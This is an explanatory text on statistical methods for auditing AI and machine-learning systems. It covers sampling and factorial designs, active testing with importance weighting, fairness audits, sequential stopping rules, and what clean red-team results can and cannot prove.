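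A common rule for a first experiment is to make ten runs per input variable. Loeppky, Sacks and Welch (2008), in *Choosing the Sample Size of a Computer Experiment*, found support for it in simulations and real programs. In a model of yeast cells with four inputs, going beyond 40 runs reduced the prediction error only slightly. Santner and colleagues note that ten points along a line are dense, while 100 points in ten dimensions are very sparse. The rule can still work with many inputs if only a few strongly affect the output, but it fails even with one input if the output rises and falls many times over that input's range.

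All of these criteria give each part of the input space equal importance unless the researcher adds weights. An auditor could weight by P to demand more accurate predictions for common applicants, but that again requires knowing P.

### What the method assumes about the inputs

McKay and colleagues assumed that the researcher knows how the inputs are distributed and that they vary independently. They divided each input's range into bands of equal probability, not necessarily equal width. If a fifth of a bank's applicants earn less than $18,000, the lowest of five income bands ends there. When both assumptions hold, the average over a Latin hypercube is an unbiased estimate of the average in real use. With bands of equal width, it estimates the average for an imaginary population spread evenly over every range.

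A Latin hypercube can give the wrong error rate when inputs are related, even if it matches each input's distribution. Suppose half of a bank's applicants have low incomes and half have low savings, but only 10% have both a low income and high savings. If a lending model makes mistakes on exactly that 10%, its error rate in real use is 10%. A Latin hypercube shuffles income and savings separately, so on average 25% of its applicants will have that combination, and the estimated error rate will tend towards 25%. Stein described a way to construct Latin hypercubes for related inputs, but to use it the auditor has to know how the inputs are related.

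*One Size Fits None* (Ross and Lo, 2026) shows when independent inputs are useful. Ross and Lo asked four OpenAI models, GPT-4o and three versions of GPT-5.4, to recommend investments for 1,000 invented clients, whose profiles were sampled with a Latin hypercube. Clients were aged 25 to 75, with incomes from $15,000 to $920,000 and savings of up to $8,192,000. The correlation between age and savings was only 0.025, although real people usually have more savings at 60 than at 25. Ross and Lo then fitted simpler statistical models to predict each recommendation from the client's profile. Self-reported risk tolerance accounted for 54% to 88% of the predictive weight for the share put into equities, depending on the model, while income contributed little.

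The unrealistic clients helped with this question because, if age, income and savings had risen together, Ross and Lo could not easily have told which of them affected the advice. But the percentages still depend on the design, which gave the four levels of risk tolerance balanced shares of the clients. If nearly all of an adviser's real clients called themselves moderate investors, risk tolerance could explain little of the variation in the advice they got. Ross and Lo leave tests on realistic client profiles to future work.

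Whether test inputs are evenly spread also depends on the scale. If savings range from $1,000 to $1 million and the auditor spreads test applicants evenly in dollars, about 90% of them will have more than $100,000. If the auditor spreads them evenly on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies savings by the same amount, only a third will. Both designs cover the full range, and the lending model doesn't determine which is right.

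### A narrow fault that even coverage misses

Suppose a lending model fails badly only when each of four inputs (income, savings, age and loan size) lies in one particular tenth of its range. The fault fills 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1/10,000, of the space of possible applications. An auditor tests 1,000 applicants from a Latin hypercube with bands of equal width. Exactly 100 have an income in the faulty tenth, and the same is true of savings, age and loan size. On average, though, only 10 have both income and savings in the faulty tenths, 1 has age there too, and 0.1 meet all four conditions.

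The chance that the audit finds the fault is therefore at most 10%, even though the test inputs cover the range of each variable evenly. Random sampling also gives 0.1 expected hits, so the Latin hypercube has no advantage here. With random sampling, the auditor would need about 30,000 applicants for a 95% chance of at least one hit.

Arranging the points more cleverly would not solve the problem. Cutting each range into tenths gives 10,000 cells, and 1,000 probes can land in at most 1,000 of them. If the fault is equally likely to be in any cell, no design fixed in advance can find it more than 10% of the time. Checking how well the results predict the model's behaviour elsewhere would not help much either, because an error in 1/10,000 of the space hardly changes the average prediction error.

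The fault may still matter in real use. If young people with low incomes, few savings and small loans make up 5% of a bank's applicants, and the fault affects all of them, a sample of 1,000 real applications would contain about 50 failures. If the fault instead affected a combination that almost no real applicant has, the sample would probably miss it too.

Orthogonal arrays extend even coverage from single inputs to combinations. In an array of strength 2, every combination of bands appears equally often for every pair of inputs, and in an array of strength 3 the same holds for every group of three. Koehler and Owen report that averages over such arrays also largely avoid the random error from interactions between two inputs at strength 2, or among three at strength 3. With ten bands numbered 0 to 9, an auditor can build an array of strength 3 by using every combination of income, savings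 and age bands once and setting the loan-size band to the last digit of their sum. These 1,000 applicants would certainly reveal a fault that depended on only three of the inputs and affected everyone in one combination of their bands. A Latin hypercube of the same size would miss it about 37% of the time. The array still has only a 10% chance of revealing the fault that depends on all four inputs.

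### Factorial designs for language models

An auditor can describe a prompt by features such as its topic, its language, the kind of user and the format of the request, even though a prompt has no numerical range to divide into bands. A full factorial design tests every combination of these features, so ten topics, six languages, four kinds of user and five formats give 1,200 kinds of prompt. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so repeated runs are useful, but they multiply the number of tests.

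*Syntactic Framing Fragility*, a 2026 audit of ethical decisions, used a full factorial design, testing every combination of model, scenario and sentence form. It took 30 samples per combination and collected 39,975 valid decisions. *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments* (2026) compared several experimental designs under the same budget of responses, using a four-factor prompt experiment on a DeepSeek model with eight responses per prompt. It varied two of the factors, the length of the prompt and how specific a role it gave the model, mainly to keep them from distorting the effects of the two factors of interest.

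Covering arrays require fewer prompts because they test every combination of any two features, or any three, but not every combination of all the features. In the example with 1,200 kinds of prompt, an array for pairs needs at least 60 prompts, because there are 60 combinations of topic and language. *TestifAI* (2026), a study of deep-learning systems, points out that this approach assumes most failures involve only a few features. An auditor can rarely verify this for a language model in advance.

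Whether a set of tests covers every pair also depends on how the auditor defines a feature. *M³-Test* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, gives the example of altering both the image and the text. Suppose there are five types of alteration for each, at three strengths. If every combination of type and strength counts as one value, there are 15 image variants and 15 text variants, and covering all pairs takes 225 tests. If type and strength are separate features, 25 tests can cover all pairs, but many of the 225 pairs of image and text variants go untested. An auditor could truthfully report complete pairwise coverage either way. *M³-Test* therefore judges a set of tests by the failures it exposes, and cites earlier research in which covering more of a network's neurons did not reliably find more defects.

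A fractional factorial design omits combinations in a way that still lets researchers estimate the main effects. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) applied one to the training of small language models with five ingredients, each switched on or off. The researchers coded each switch as +1 or −1 and ran only the 16 of 32 combinations in which the five codes multiply to +1. This design separates the effects of single switches and pairs from one another, but it cannot distinguish the effect of a pair from the joint effect of the other three switches.

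The same design could mislead an auditor testing prompts. Suppose the five features are topic, language, user, format and length, with two values each, and a model fails only when a layperson sends a long request in a particular format. In the 16 combinations, the product of the codes for user, format and length always equals the product of the codes for topic and language. The results would therefore show an interaction between topic and language, even though the failures depend on neither. The auditor would see the failure, since two of the 16 combinations trigger it, but the standard analysis could attribute it to the wrong features.

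Smaller designs cannot include every pair. *TCARD* (2026) uses 21 prompts to screen 15 instructions that might improve a model's answers, such as giving it a role or asking it to check its work. Each prompt contains three of the instructions, so the 21 are a small share of the 455 possible prompts. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B on the same 200 mathematics problems with every prompt, so that differences in the score came only from the instructions. But 21 prompts with three pairs each can contain at most 63 of the 105 possible pairs, so at least 42 pairs are never tested. The design suits a search for instructions that help on their own, but it could easily miss two that are harmful only in combination.

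### Choosing prompts by their distance in an embedding

An auditor can use an embedding model instead of defining features by hand. The model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two lists then replaces the distance between two applicants, and the auditor can choose prompts that lie far apart.

Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent and Distinctive*, propose this to shorten benchmarks and correct what they call coverage bias. They argue that if a benchmark has many similar chemistry questions, models that are good at chemistry get inflated scores. They selected subsets of four benchmarks using six embedding models and three measures of distance, then compared the subsets' rankings of 66 language models with those from the full benchmarks. The rankings agreed closely, with an average rank correlation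 of about 0.97, but the correlation fell below 0.95 in about 16% of the configurations.

These results provide little evidence about whether an even spread of prompts is better. The method, as the paper defines it, links two prompts when their distance exceeds a threshold, then selects the largest set in which no two prompts are linked. The selected prompts are therefore similar, although the paper describes them as diverse. Agreement between rankings is also a weak test when the models differ so much. On GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, accuracy ranged from 17% to 80%, and the subsets kept an average of about 216 of the 446 questions. A random subset of that size would typically change a model's score by only two or three percentage points, so almost any selection would preserve most of the ranking.

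Calling the coverage biased also assumes that there is a correct share of chemistry questions. A benchmark meant to predict performance for a chemical company may need more chemistry questions than one for the general public.

Even spacing has a clearer meaning for income than for text. An income of $30,000 lies halfway between $20,000 and $40,000, and an auditor can always create an applicant who has it. The point halfway between two prompts in an embedding usually corresponds to no sentence, so auditors generally choose from existing prompts. If none of those are in Swahili, even the most diverse subset will contain none. Distances also depend on the embedding model. Kjorvezir and colleagues found that the distribution of distances varied so much between models and measures that they set each threshold as a percentile instead of a fixed distance. Two requests for a drug dose may also lie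 close together in an embedding even though one is for an adult and the other for a baby, which a safe reply has to take into account.

Categories made by hand have a similar problem, because the number of topics or formats is arbitrary. If an auditor sends 100 prompts on each of ten topics, one of which is health, then health makes up 10% of the test. If the auditor splits health into five medical specialties and still sends 100 prompts per topic, health makes up 500 of 1,400 prompts, or 36%.

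## Choosing each query from earlier answers, and correcting the bias

An auditor who fixes every probe in advance, as with a Latin hypercube, keeps testing kinds of input that the system has already handled well many times. In adaptive sampling, the auditor chooses each new probe based on earlier answers. This is most useful when the number of probes is limited, as when a developer caps queries or a doctor may need ten minutes to judge whether one piece of medical advice was safe. With only a few hundred such judgements available, the auditor wants to use them on inputs where the outcome is in doubt.

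However, the plain average of the results is then biased. Suppose a lending model has decided ten applications, one of them wrongly, and the auditor can get an expert review of only one. The auditor suspects the mistaken decision, and picks it with a probability of 55% and each of the others with a probability of 5%. Over many such audits, the average error rate would be 55%, although the true rate is 10%. In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) expect the same kind of bias when auditors test the inputs a model is least certain about, because those inputs tend to be harder than average. Developers who choose training examples this way face a similar bias. *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (2021) explains that in training this bias partly cancels an opposite error, which arises because models do better on examples they have learned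 from. Testing has no such opposite error, so the full bias remains.

### Dividing 900 probes among three kinds of request

Before choosing individual probes, an auditor can decide how many to draw from each kind of input, or stratum. The chat assistant from earlier fails on 0.01% of ordinary requests, 1% of sensitive ones and 20% of high-risk ones, for an overall failure rate of 0.04% in real use. If the auditor sends 900 probes and weights each stratum's failure rate by its share of real use, the standard error of the overall estimate depends on how the auditor divides the probes among the strata.

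| Division of the probes | Ordinary | Sensitive | High-risk | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws from real use | about 890 | about 9 | about 1 | 0.067 |
| In proportion to expected failures | 223 | 226 | 451 | 0.067 |
| Equal numbers | 300 | 300 | 300 | 0.057 |
| Neyman allocation | 789 | 79 | 32 | 0.038 |

Neyman allocation, which Jerzy Neyman published in 1934, gives the smallest standard error for a fixed number of probes. It assigns probes to each stratum in proportion to the stratum's size times the standard deviation of the outcome within it (*TS-Neyman*, 2026). For a failure rate p, that standard deviation is the square root of p(1 − p), or about 0.01 for ordinary requests, 0.1 for sensitive ones and 0.4 for high-risk ones.

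The outcome of a high-risk request is therefore 40 times as variable as that of an ordinary one. But ordinary requests are 989 times as common, and an error in their failure rate counts 989 times as much in the total, so 88% of the probes still go to ordinary requests, which almost never fail. Drawing requests at random would take about 2,800 probes to reach the same precision.

Even with the best division, the standard error is nearly as large as the failure rate. There is a 92% chance that none of the 789 ordinary requests fails, in which case the estimate omits the quarter of failures that ordinary requests cause. If one fails, the estimate rises by 0.125 percentage points, which is three times the true rate.

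To use the rule, the auditor must know the standard deviations, which depend on the failure rates the audit is meant to find. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) proposes querying a language model a few times on every question, then dividing the remaining budget according to the standard deviations in this pilot. This can go badly wrong when failures are rare. A pilot of 30 probes per stratum would almost certainly show no failures on ordinary requests, so their estimated standard deviation would be zero and they would get no further probes. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a proof that noise from a small pilot can make this method less efficient than an equal division. An auditor can reserve a minimum number of probes for each stratum, or keep revising the division as answers arrive, as *TS-Neyman* does.

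### How active testing weights each probe

Active testing applies the same idea to single inputs. It relies on a surrogate, a second model that predicts where the audited system will do badly. Kossen and colleagues call the size of an error the loss, which can be as simple as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Their procedure has these steps:

1. The auditor collects a pool of N inputs whose correct answers are unknown.
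2. The surrogate predicts the system's loss on every untested input.
3. The auditor draws the next input at random, with probabilities in proportion to the predicted losses.
4. An expert supplies the correct answer for that input. The auditor records the loss and the probability, q, with which the draw picked that input.
5. The auditor may retrain the surrogate on the new answer, then repeats steps 2 to 4 until M inputs have been tested.
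6. The auditor averages the M losses after multiplying each by a weight.

The weighted average is the levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE:

LURE = (1/M) × the sum of v(m) × loss(m), for m = 1 to M

v(m) = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1) × q(m)) − 1]

At step m, N − m + 1 inputs are still untested, so a purely random draw would pick each with probability 1/(N − m + 1). Dividing this by q(m) gives an importance weight, which is small for inputs that the auditor was especially likely to pick. If the auditor draws purely at random, the weight equals 1, so the bracket is zero and LURE is the plain average.

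The factor (N − M)/(N − m) is there because the auditor never tests the same input twice. It is smallest for the first probe and rises to 1 for the last. When the auditor tests almost the whole pool, the factor is close to zero for most probes, so their weights are close to 1 and LURE approaches the plain average over the pool. It should, because little is left to estimate.

Suppose the auditor tests 900 inputs from a pool of 10,000. The first input gets a weight of 0.14 if it was 20 times as likely to be picked as under a random draw, and 1.91 if it was half as likely. In the example of the ten loan decisions, the wrong one gets a weight of 1/(10 × 0.55), or 0.18. The auditor finds it 55% of the time, so the estimates average 10%, which is the true rate.

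*On Statistical Bias in Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) derives LURE from a simpler estimator. At every step, the auditor can add the losses already found to an estimate, based on the latest draw, of the total loss on the remaining inputs. These estimates are unbiased, and so is their average. But the average gives early draws more weight than later ones, even when the auditor draws every input at random. LURE evens out the weights, which reduces the variance.

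LURE is unbiased even if the surrogate is poor, as long as every untested input has some chance of being picked. The surrogate affects only the precision of the estimate. If it predicted every loss exactly, a single probe would be enough. The auditor of the ten loan decisions would always pick the one incorrect decision, give it a weight of 1/10, and get an error rate of 10% every time.

A surrogate can rarely predict which individual requests will fail, only which kinds fail more often. In that case, drawing requests in proportion to predicted loss is no longer the best rule. In the table above, dividing the probes in proportion to expected failures gives a standard error of 0.067, no better than random draws, because too few probes go to ordinary requests. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) instead uses draws in proportion to the square root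 of the expected squared loss. When the loss is 0 or 1, this is the square root of the predicted failure rate. Under this rule, about 785 of the 900 probes would go to ordinary requests, which is close to Neyman allocation.

### What active testing saves on language models

Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, reduced the method's computation enough to make it practical for language models. They built each surrogate by giving a language model a few labelled examples in its prompt, and did not update it afterwards. They then estimated the losses of two Llama 2 models, with 7 and 70 billion parameters, on four text-classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review was positive. Across tasks, models and budgets of up to 400 labels, the median squared error of these estimates was 32% lower than with random sampling, which would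 have needed nearly 50% more labels to be as accurate. The smaller model also worked as a surrogate for the larger one.

Standard active testing reduces the number of correct answers the auditor must obtain, but not the number of queries, because the auditor first runs the audited model on the whole pool to compare its answers with the surrogate's. An outside auditor may not be allowed that many queries. Berrada and colleagues found that they could choose inputs well without any answers from the 70-billion-parameter model, by favouring inputs on which the surrogate was uncertain. With this method, the auditor queries the audited model only on the chosen inputs.

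The method failed in one case, when the larger model was its own surrogate on film reviews. Berrada and colleagues found that 75% of the 45 reviews with the highest loss under that model were mislabeled. Removing high-loss reviews solved the problem. Active testing selects inputs where a confident model appears to be wrong more often than others, so it also selects mislabeled inputs more often, and a better surrogate can make this worse.

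Other methods have produced savings of similar size. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) groups questions into strata by how much a surrogate's answers to the same question vary in meaning. It needed on average 22.9% fewer expert labels than uniform sampling for the same precision. In *Generative Active Testing*, Anantha Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice questions in medicine and science. They turned each question into a statement for the model to judge true or false, to make its confidence comparable across questions. Their best rule for choosing questions reduced the error by about 40% compared with random sampling.

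However, only two of the nine rules that Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues tried on the same three datasets had a lower average error than random sampling. Choosing questions by the model's raw uncertainty gave 4.5 times the error of random sampling on one medical dataset, because the model was often confident when it was wrong. An auditor who picked a plausible rule without testing it first could easily have done worse than random sampling.

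### Using cheap predictions for the rest of the pool

Ashouritaklimi and colleagues reduce the dependence on the surrogate by adding cheap guesses at the correct answers. A separate predictor guesses the answer for every input in the pool, and the auditor calculates the audited model's loss against each guess. Each true loss then becomes:

true loss − λ × (loss against the guess − average loss against the guesses over the pool)

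The auditor applies LURE to these corrected losses. The subtracted term averages zero over the pool, so the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary LURE. Suppose λ is 1 and the model's average loss against the guesses is 0.1. If the guesses are all correct, a loss of 1 becomes 1 − (1 − 0.1) = 0.1, and a loss of 0 becomes 0 − (0 − 0.1) = 0.1. Every corrected loss is the same, so it no longer matters which inputs the auditor tested.

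Guesses are imperfect in practice, and the gain depends on how strongly the correction correlates with the error of ordinary LURE. With the best λ, a correlation of 0.8 reduces the variance to 36% of ordinary LURE's. A badly chosen λ can increase the variance.

In tests with up to 500 labels on four numerical datasets and two image datasets, the method nearly always had a lower median squared error than random sampling and LURE. On both image datasets, ordinary LURE did worse than random sampling, probably because its surrogate predicted the losses poorly. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues also derive confidence intervals for both their method and LURE that are valid for large samples. But the method needs the audited model's answer to every input in the pool, so it suits an auditor who can easily run many queries but has difficulty getting expert judgements.

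### Querying where two surrogates disagree about fairness

An auditor estimating a gap between groups needs probes that reduce uncertainty about the gap's size, and these may not be the ones with the highest losses. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents the Bounded Active Fairness Auditor (BAFA) for this purpose. BAFA measures how well a system ranks inputs, for example how often it scores a toxic comment above a harmless one, and compares this between two groups.

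Among the surrogates whose scores stay close to the system's on all inputs queried so far, BAFA looks for the one with the largest gap between the groups and the one with the smallest. It then queries the system on the inputs where these two disagree most. The new answers rule out some surrogates, so the largest and smallest gaps move closer together. When half the difference between them is within the auditor's tolerance, BAFA reports their midpoint.

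Hartmann and colleagues counted the queries needed to bring the average error over 20 runs below a target. They also tested BAFA's surrogates with ordinary stratified queries, which shows how much the choice of queries contributes.

| Dataset | Target error | BAFA | Same type of surrogates, stratified queries | Stratified sampling alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 0.02 | 144 | 457 | 5,956 |
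| CivilComments | 0.05 | 80 | 137 | 452 |
| Bias-in-Bios | 0.02 | 340 | 512 | 1,748 |
| Bias-in-Bios | 0.05 | 148 | 210 | 212 |

At the stricter target on CivilComments, a set of comments from news sites, BAFA needed 41 times fewer queries than stratified sampling. Most of the saving came from the surrogates, which cut the number by a factor of 13. Choosing the queries cut it by a further factor of about 3. The overall saving is uncertain, because the 95% interval for stratified sampling ran from 1,268 to 7,652 queries.

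The CivilComments test favoured BAFA. The audited system was a relative of BERT, the small language model that BAFA uses for its surrogates, and Hartmann and colleagues had trained it to have a large gap of about 0.14. Bias-in-Bios, a set of short biographies, was a harder test because the audited system was GPT-4.1-mini, which is much larger and built differently. BAFA did worse than the simpler methods for the first 100 to 120 queries. The true gap was only 0.02 to 0.045, so an auditor who reported no gap without sending any queries would have been within the looser target of 0.05. At the stricter target, BAFA's advantage was about fivefold.

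BAFA always picks the inputs with the most disagreement, so it has no selection probabilities to divide by and cannot use LURE. It takes its estimate from the surrogates and uses the pool's mix of groups and labels to limit the bias. On CivilComments, the true gap lay between the two extremes more than 95% of the time. This happened less often on Bias-in-Bios, and Hartmann and colleagues advise against treating that range as a guarantee when the surrogate and the audited system are built differently.

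### Asking only for comparisons between groups

*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) proposes queries that reveal less about the model. The auditor submits one person from each group, and the model's owner returns only the differences between the decisions. For a lending model, the answer is 0 if it approves or rejects both applicants and 1 if it approves only the first. The average of these answers equals the gap in approval rates however the auditor pairs the applicants, because averaging the differences gives the same result as subtracting one group's average from the other's.

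Ajarra and Basu's algorithm, ALeBi, queries combinations on which the remaining candidate explanations disagree. After 1,000 queries, it generally had a smaller error than random sampling within each group or trying to reconstruct the whole model, although reconstruction was essentially exact when it succeeded. Ajarra and Basu present the limited answers as protection against copying the model, but this protection is partial because an answer of 1 or −1 from a yes-or-no model reveals both decisions.

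They also consider an owner who falsifies some answers to hide a gap. As a defence, the auditor sends many similar combinations and takes the most common answer. In one test on a recidivism dataset, where each answer had a 40% chance of being falsified, the error with this defence rose from 0.019 to 0.021, while the reconstruction method's error rose from 0 to 0.074. The defence assumes that the model treats similar combinations alike and that each answer is more likely to be genuine than falsified. It does not cover an owner who answers every query from a fairer model.

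### Stopping early without raising false alarms

An auditor who receives answers one at a time will want to stop as soon as the result is clear. Doing this with an ordinary significance test raises the rate of false alarms. A test at the 5% level wrongly flags a fair system 5% of the time if the auditor runs it once. If the auditor runs it after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first significant result, the rate rises to about 19%.

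Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, avoid this with an imaginary gambler who bets that the system is unfair. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1. In each round, the auditor obtains the system's decisions on one person from group A and one from group B, with 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, and updates the wealth:

new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ × (decision for A − decision for B)]

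The stake λ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and the gambler must set it before seeing the round's decisions. If the system approves both groups equally often, the multiplier averages 1 whatever the stake, so the gambler's wealth does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check the wealth after every round and declare the system unfair if the wealth reaches 20, while keeping the false-alarm rate at or below 5%.

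With a stake of 0.5, a round in which only the person from group A is approved multiplies the wealth by 1.5. The opposite result halves it, and equal decisions leave it unchanged. Eight rounds in favour of A and none against would be enough to stop. The expected number of rounds grows slightly faster than the inverse square of the gap, so a gap half as large takes a little more than four times as many rounds to detect.

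Chugg and colleagues compared betting with repeated ordinary tests on credit, census and insurance data. Ordinary tests that weren't corrected for repeated looks at the data sometimes stopped sooner than betting, but only with false-alarm rates above 50%. Tests with a standard correction were usually slower than betting. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) uses the same kind of bet to monitor changes in a language model's behaviour.

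With betting, the auditor can also change how they select people during the audit, as long as the new rule depends only on past answers and the auditor reweights each result. One very large possible weight slows the whole test, because the gambler must keep every stake small enough that no result can make the wealth negative. The best way to divide probes for a betting test therefore differs from the best way to divide them for estimating a rate. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) shows that Neyman allocation can give few probes to the prompts that limit the stakes most.

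*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) tested a related method that can also conclude that a system is acceptable. After every query, the method compares how well the answers fit a gap above 0.05 and a gap below it, and stops when one fits much better. The auditor queries the system about people in random order, so any reduction in queries comes from stopping early, not from choosing better probes.

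On the Adult census dataset, where the gap in favourable predictions between men and women was 0.17, the method was right in all 20 runs and needed 191 queries on average, compared with 4,000 for a test of fixed size. On Californian data with a gap of 0.09, it needed 2,349 queries, and a quarter of the runs were inconclusive. When Pitsiorlas and colleagues compared only people who actually had high incomes, the gap on Adult was about 0.08, and 70% to 80% of the runs were inconclusive.

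The fixed-size test was always right in that last comparison, but it had queried all 3,362 eligible people in the dataset, so it could calculate the answer directly. The inconclusive sequential audits had also queried everyone, but their formula treated the answers as draws from an infinite population and so didn't account for having no one left to test. Pitsiorlas and colleagues also state that their stopping limits do not guarantee exact error rates, unlike the betting test.

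### Poor surrogates, unsuitable pools and reused probes

A poor surrogate does not bias LURE, but it can make the estimate from a single audit very inaccurate. Suppose the surrogate predicts with high confidence that the assistant handles requests in Swahili well, so each one gets a hundredth of the probability it would have under random sampling. If the auditor happens to draw one and it fails, its weight is close to 100 in a large pool, and with 900 probes that failure adds about 11 percentage points to the estimate. More often, the auditor draws none, and the estimate is too low. The margin of error will then look small too, because it depends on the results the auditor has seen. Kossen and colleagues recommend choosing a surrogate from a different model family than the audited model, so that the two make different mistakes. Drawing some of the probes at random also limits the weights,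 as in ordinary reweighting.

LURE estimates the average over the pool, so no surrogate can correct a pool that differs from real use. A good surrogate would help an auditor with records from Wyoming learn more quickly how a Californian lender's model treats people in Wyoming, but not how it treats Californians.

Probes chosen for one question may also suit another badly. The 789, 79 and 32 probes in the example give the most precise estimate of the failure rate in real use. If a regulator later asks how often the assistant fails on high-risk requests, only the 32 high-risk probes count, and the standard error is 7 percentage points on a failure rate of 20%. The same probes would work well for measuring a trait that is equally common in all three kinds of request, such as long replies, where they would be as precise as about 806 random draws.

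An auditor who plans for both questions from the start loses little precision on real use. If the auditor sends 200 high-risk requests and divides the other 700 between ordinary and sensitive ones by Neyman's rule, the standard error for high-risk requests falls to 2.8 percentage points, while the standard error for real use rises only from 0.038 to 0.041.

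## Looking for rare failures, and what finding none shows

An auditor may look for rare failures so that the developer can fix them, or may want to show that failures are already rare enough to accept. Software engineers argued for years over whether the same tests can serve both purposes. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) distinguishes debug testing, in which the tester picks inputs that seem likely to make a program fail, from operational testing, in which the tester draws inputs from the deployment distribution, P, and waits for failures to turn up.

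### Random tests against targeted ones

Engineers long thought random inputs were about the worst way to test a program. Many preferred partition testing, which divides the possible inputs into classes, for example by which part of the code they trigger, and tries at least one input from each class. Duran and Ntafos (1984) challenged this view in *An Evaluation of Random Testing* with simulations in which random testing was often more cost-effective.

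Hamlet and Taylor found that result so counterintuitive that they reran the simulations with other settings in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (1990). In one case there were 25 classes, each with a 2% chance of failing on nearly all its inputs and otherwise failing on less than 5% of them. One test per class found a failure more often than 25 random tests did, but 32 random tests were just as effective. In every variation of this model, random testing was at least 80% as likely as partition testing to find a failure. An engineer who needs a week to define the classes might do better to run a few more random tests.

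The simulated programs failed on about 4% of inputs, far more than released software should, and the classes were not based on where anyone expected faults. In further simulations, Hamlet and Taylor found that partition testing did clearly better than random testing when some classes isolated the inputs most likely to fail, because it then tested those inputs more heavily. They therefore recommend extra tests for suspicious code, such as routines written by the least experienced programmer or those that make their designer uneasy.

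Targeted tests are most valuable against catastrophic failures that are very rare in use. If a failure occurs once in 10 million requests, 10,000 requests drawn from real use have only a 0.1% chance of including it. A tester who suspects the cause can test it directly, which Hamlet and Taylor consider the only way to tackle such failures.

Operational tests have a different advantage, which is that they tend to reveal the most common failures first, so developers fix what users would meet most often. Frankl and colleagues compare the two approaches by how often the program still fails after testing and repair. Suppose that fault i causes a failure in a share q(i) of real use, and that each test has a probability d(i) of exposing it. If developers fix every fault they find, the expected failure rate after T tests is:

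sum of q(i) × (1 − d(i))^T over all faults

In operational testing, d(i) equals q(i). A debug tester can do better by making d(i) larger for the faults that matter. But if the tests mostly expose faults that users would almost never meet, developers fix one fault after another and the program hardly becomes more reliable, which Frankl and colleagues call the "debugger's nightmare".

In one example, a program fails in 1.5% of real use. One large fault accounts for 1 percentage point and five small ones for 0.1 points each. A debug tester aims one test at each fault, with a 50% chance of exposing each small fault and a 1% chance of exposing the large one. This tester finds at least one fault 97% of the time, while six operational tests do so only 9% of the time. But the debug tester brings the failure rate down to 1% or less in only 4.1% of cases, compared with 5.8% for the operational tester.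 Reaching that rate requires finding either the large fault or all five small ones, and the operational tester has six chances to hit the large one.

The better method can also change with the number of tests. In another example, one fault has a failure rate of 0.1% and 19 others have a rate of 0.01% each. Debug tests are good at exposing the larger fault and very bad at exposing the others. After 400 tests and fixes for the faults they expose, the expected failure rate is 0.23% with debug testing and 0.25% with operational testing. After 10,000 tests, it is 0.19% with debug testing, which has typically found none of the smaller faults, and 0.07% with operational testing.

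These calculations assume that testers notice every failure and that each fix removes the whole fault without creating new ones. A developer who fixes a language model by retraining it cannot count on the second assumption, because retraining may change the model's behaviour on many other inputs.

Debug testing cannot show how reliable a program has become, whichever method improves the program more. Frankl and colleagues stress this for safety-critical systems, where targeted tests may be the only practical way to find the remaining faults. Hamlet and Taylor add that once developers have fixed the faults a set of tests was designed to expose, passing those tests is little evidence that the program is reliable. The same applies to a language model whose developer has trained it to refuse the prompts in a public benchmark.

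### The rule of three

A clean result is a test run in which no failure occurred. Suppose an auditor sends n independent probes to a system whose failure rate on such probes is p. Each probe succeeds with probability 1 − p, so the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)^n. To find out which failure rates a clean result makes implausible, the auditor can look for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

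1. (1 − p)^n = 0.05
2. n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3
3. p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small

An auditor who finds no failures can divide 3 by the number of probes to get an upper limit on the failure rate with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand formalised it for medical research in 1983. The limit is about 1% after 300 clean probes and about 0.1% after 3,000. The 95% confidence means that any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. For 99% confidence, the auditor uses 4.6 instead of 3. Hamlet and Taylor calculate that an auditor needs about 4.6 million clean tests drawn from real use to be 99% confident that a program fails less than once in a million runs. One clean test in each of 100 classes supports a limit of only about 1 in 25.

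*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* applies the rule to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model produces no harmful reply to any of them, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. But a model that fails 0.1% of the time, which is within that limit, would get a clean result in 59.4% of such tests, since 0.999 to the power of 520 is 0.594. The paper calls this false certification. A clean result therefore doesn't show that the model never fails. Over a million similar requests, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean about 1,000 harmful replies.

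The paper gives the chance of finding no failures for a range of failure rates and test sizes. The largest of the eight test suites it reviews has 2,100 items.

| True failure rate | 520 probes | 2,100 probes | 10,000 probes | 100,000 probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
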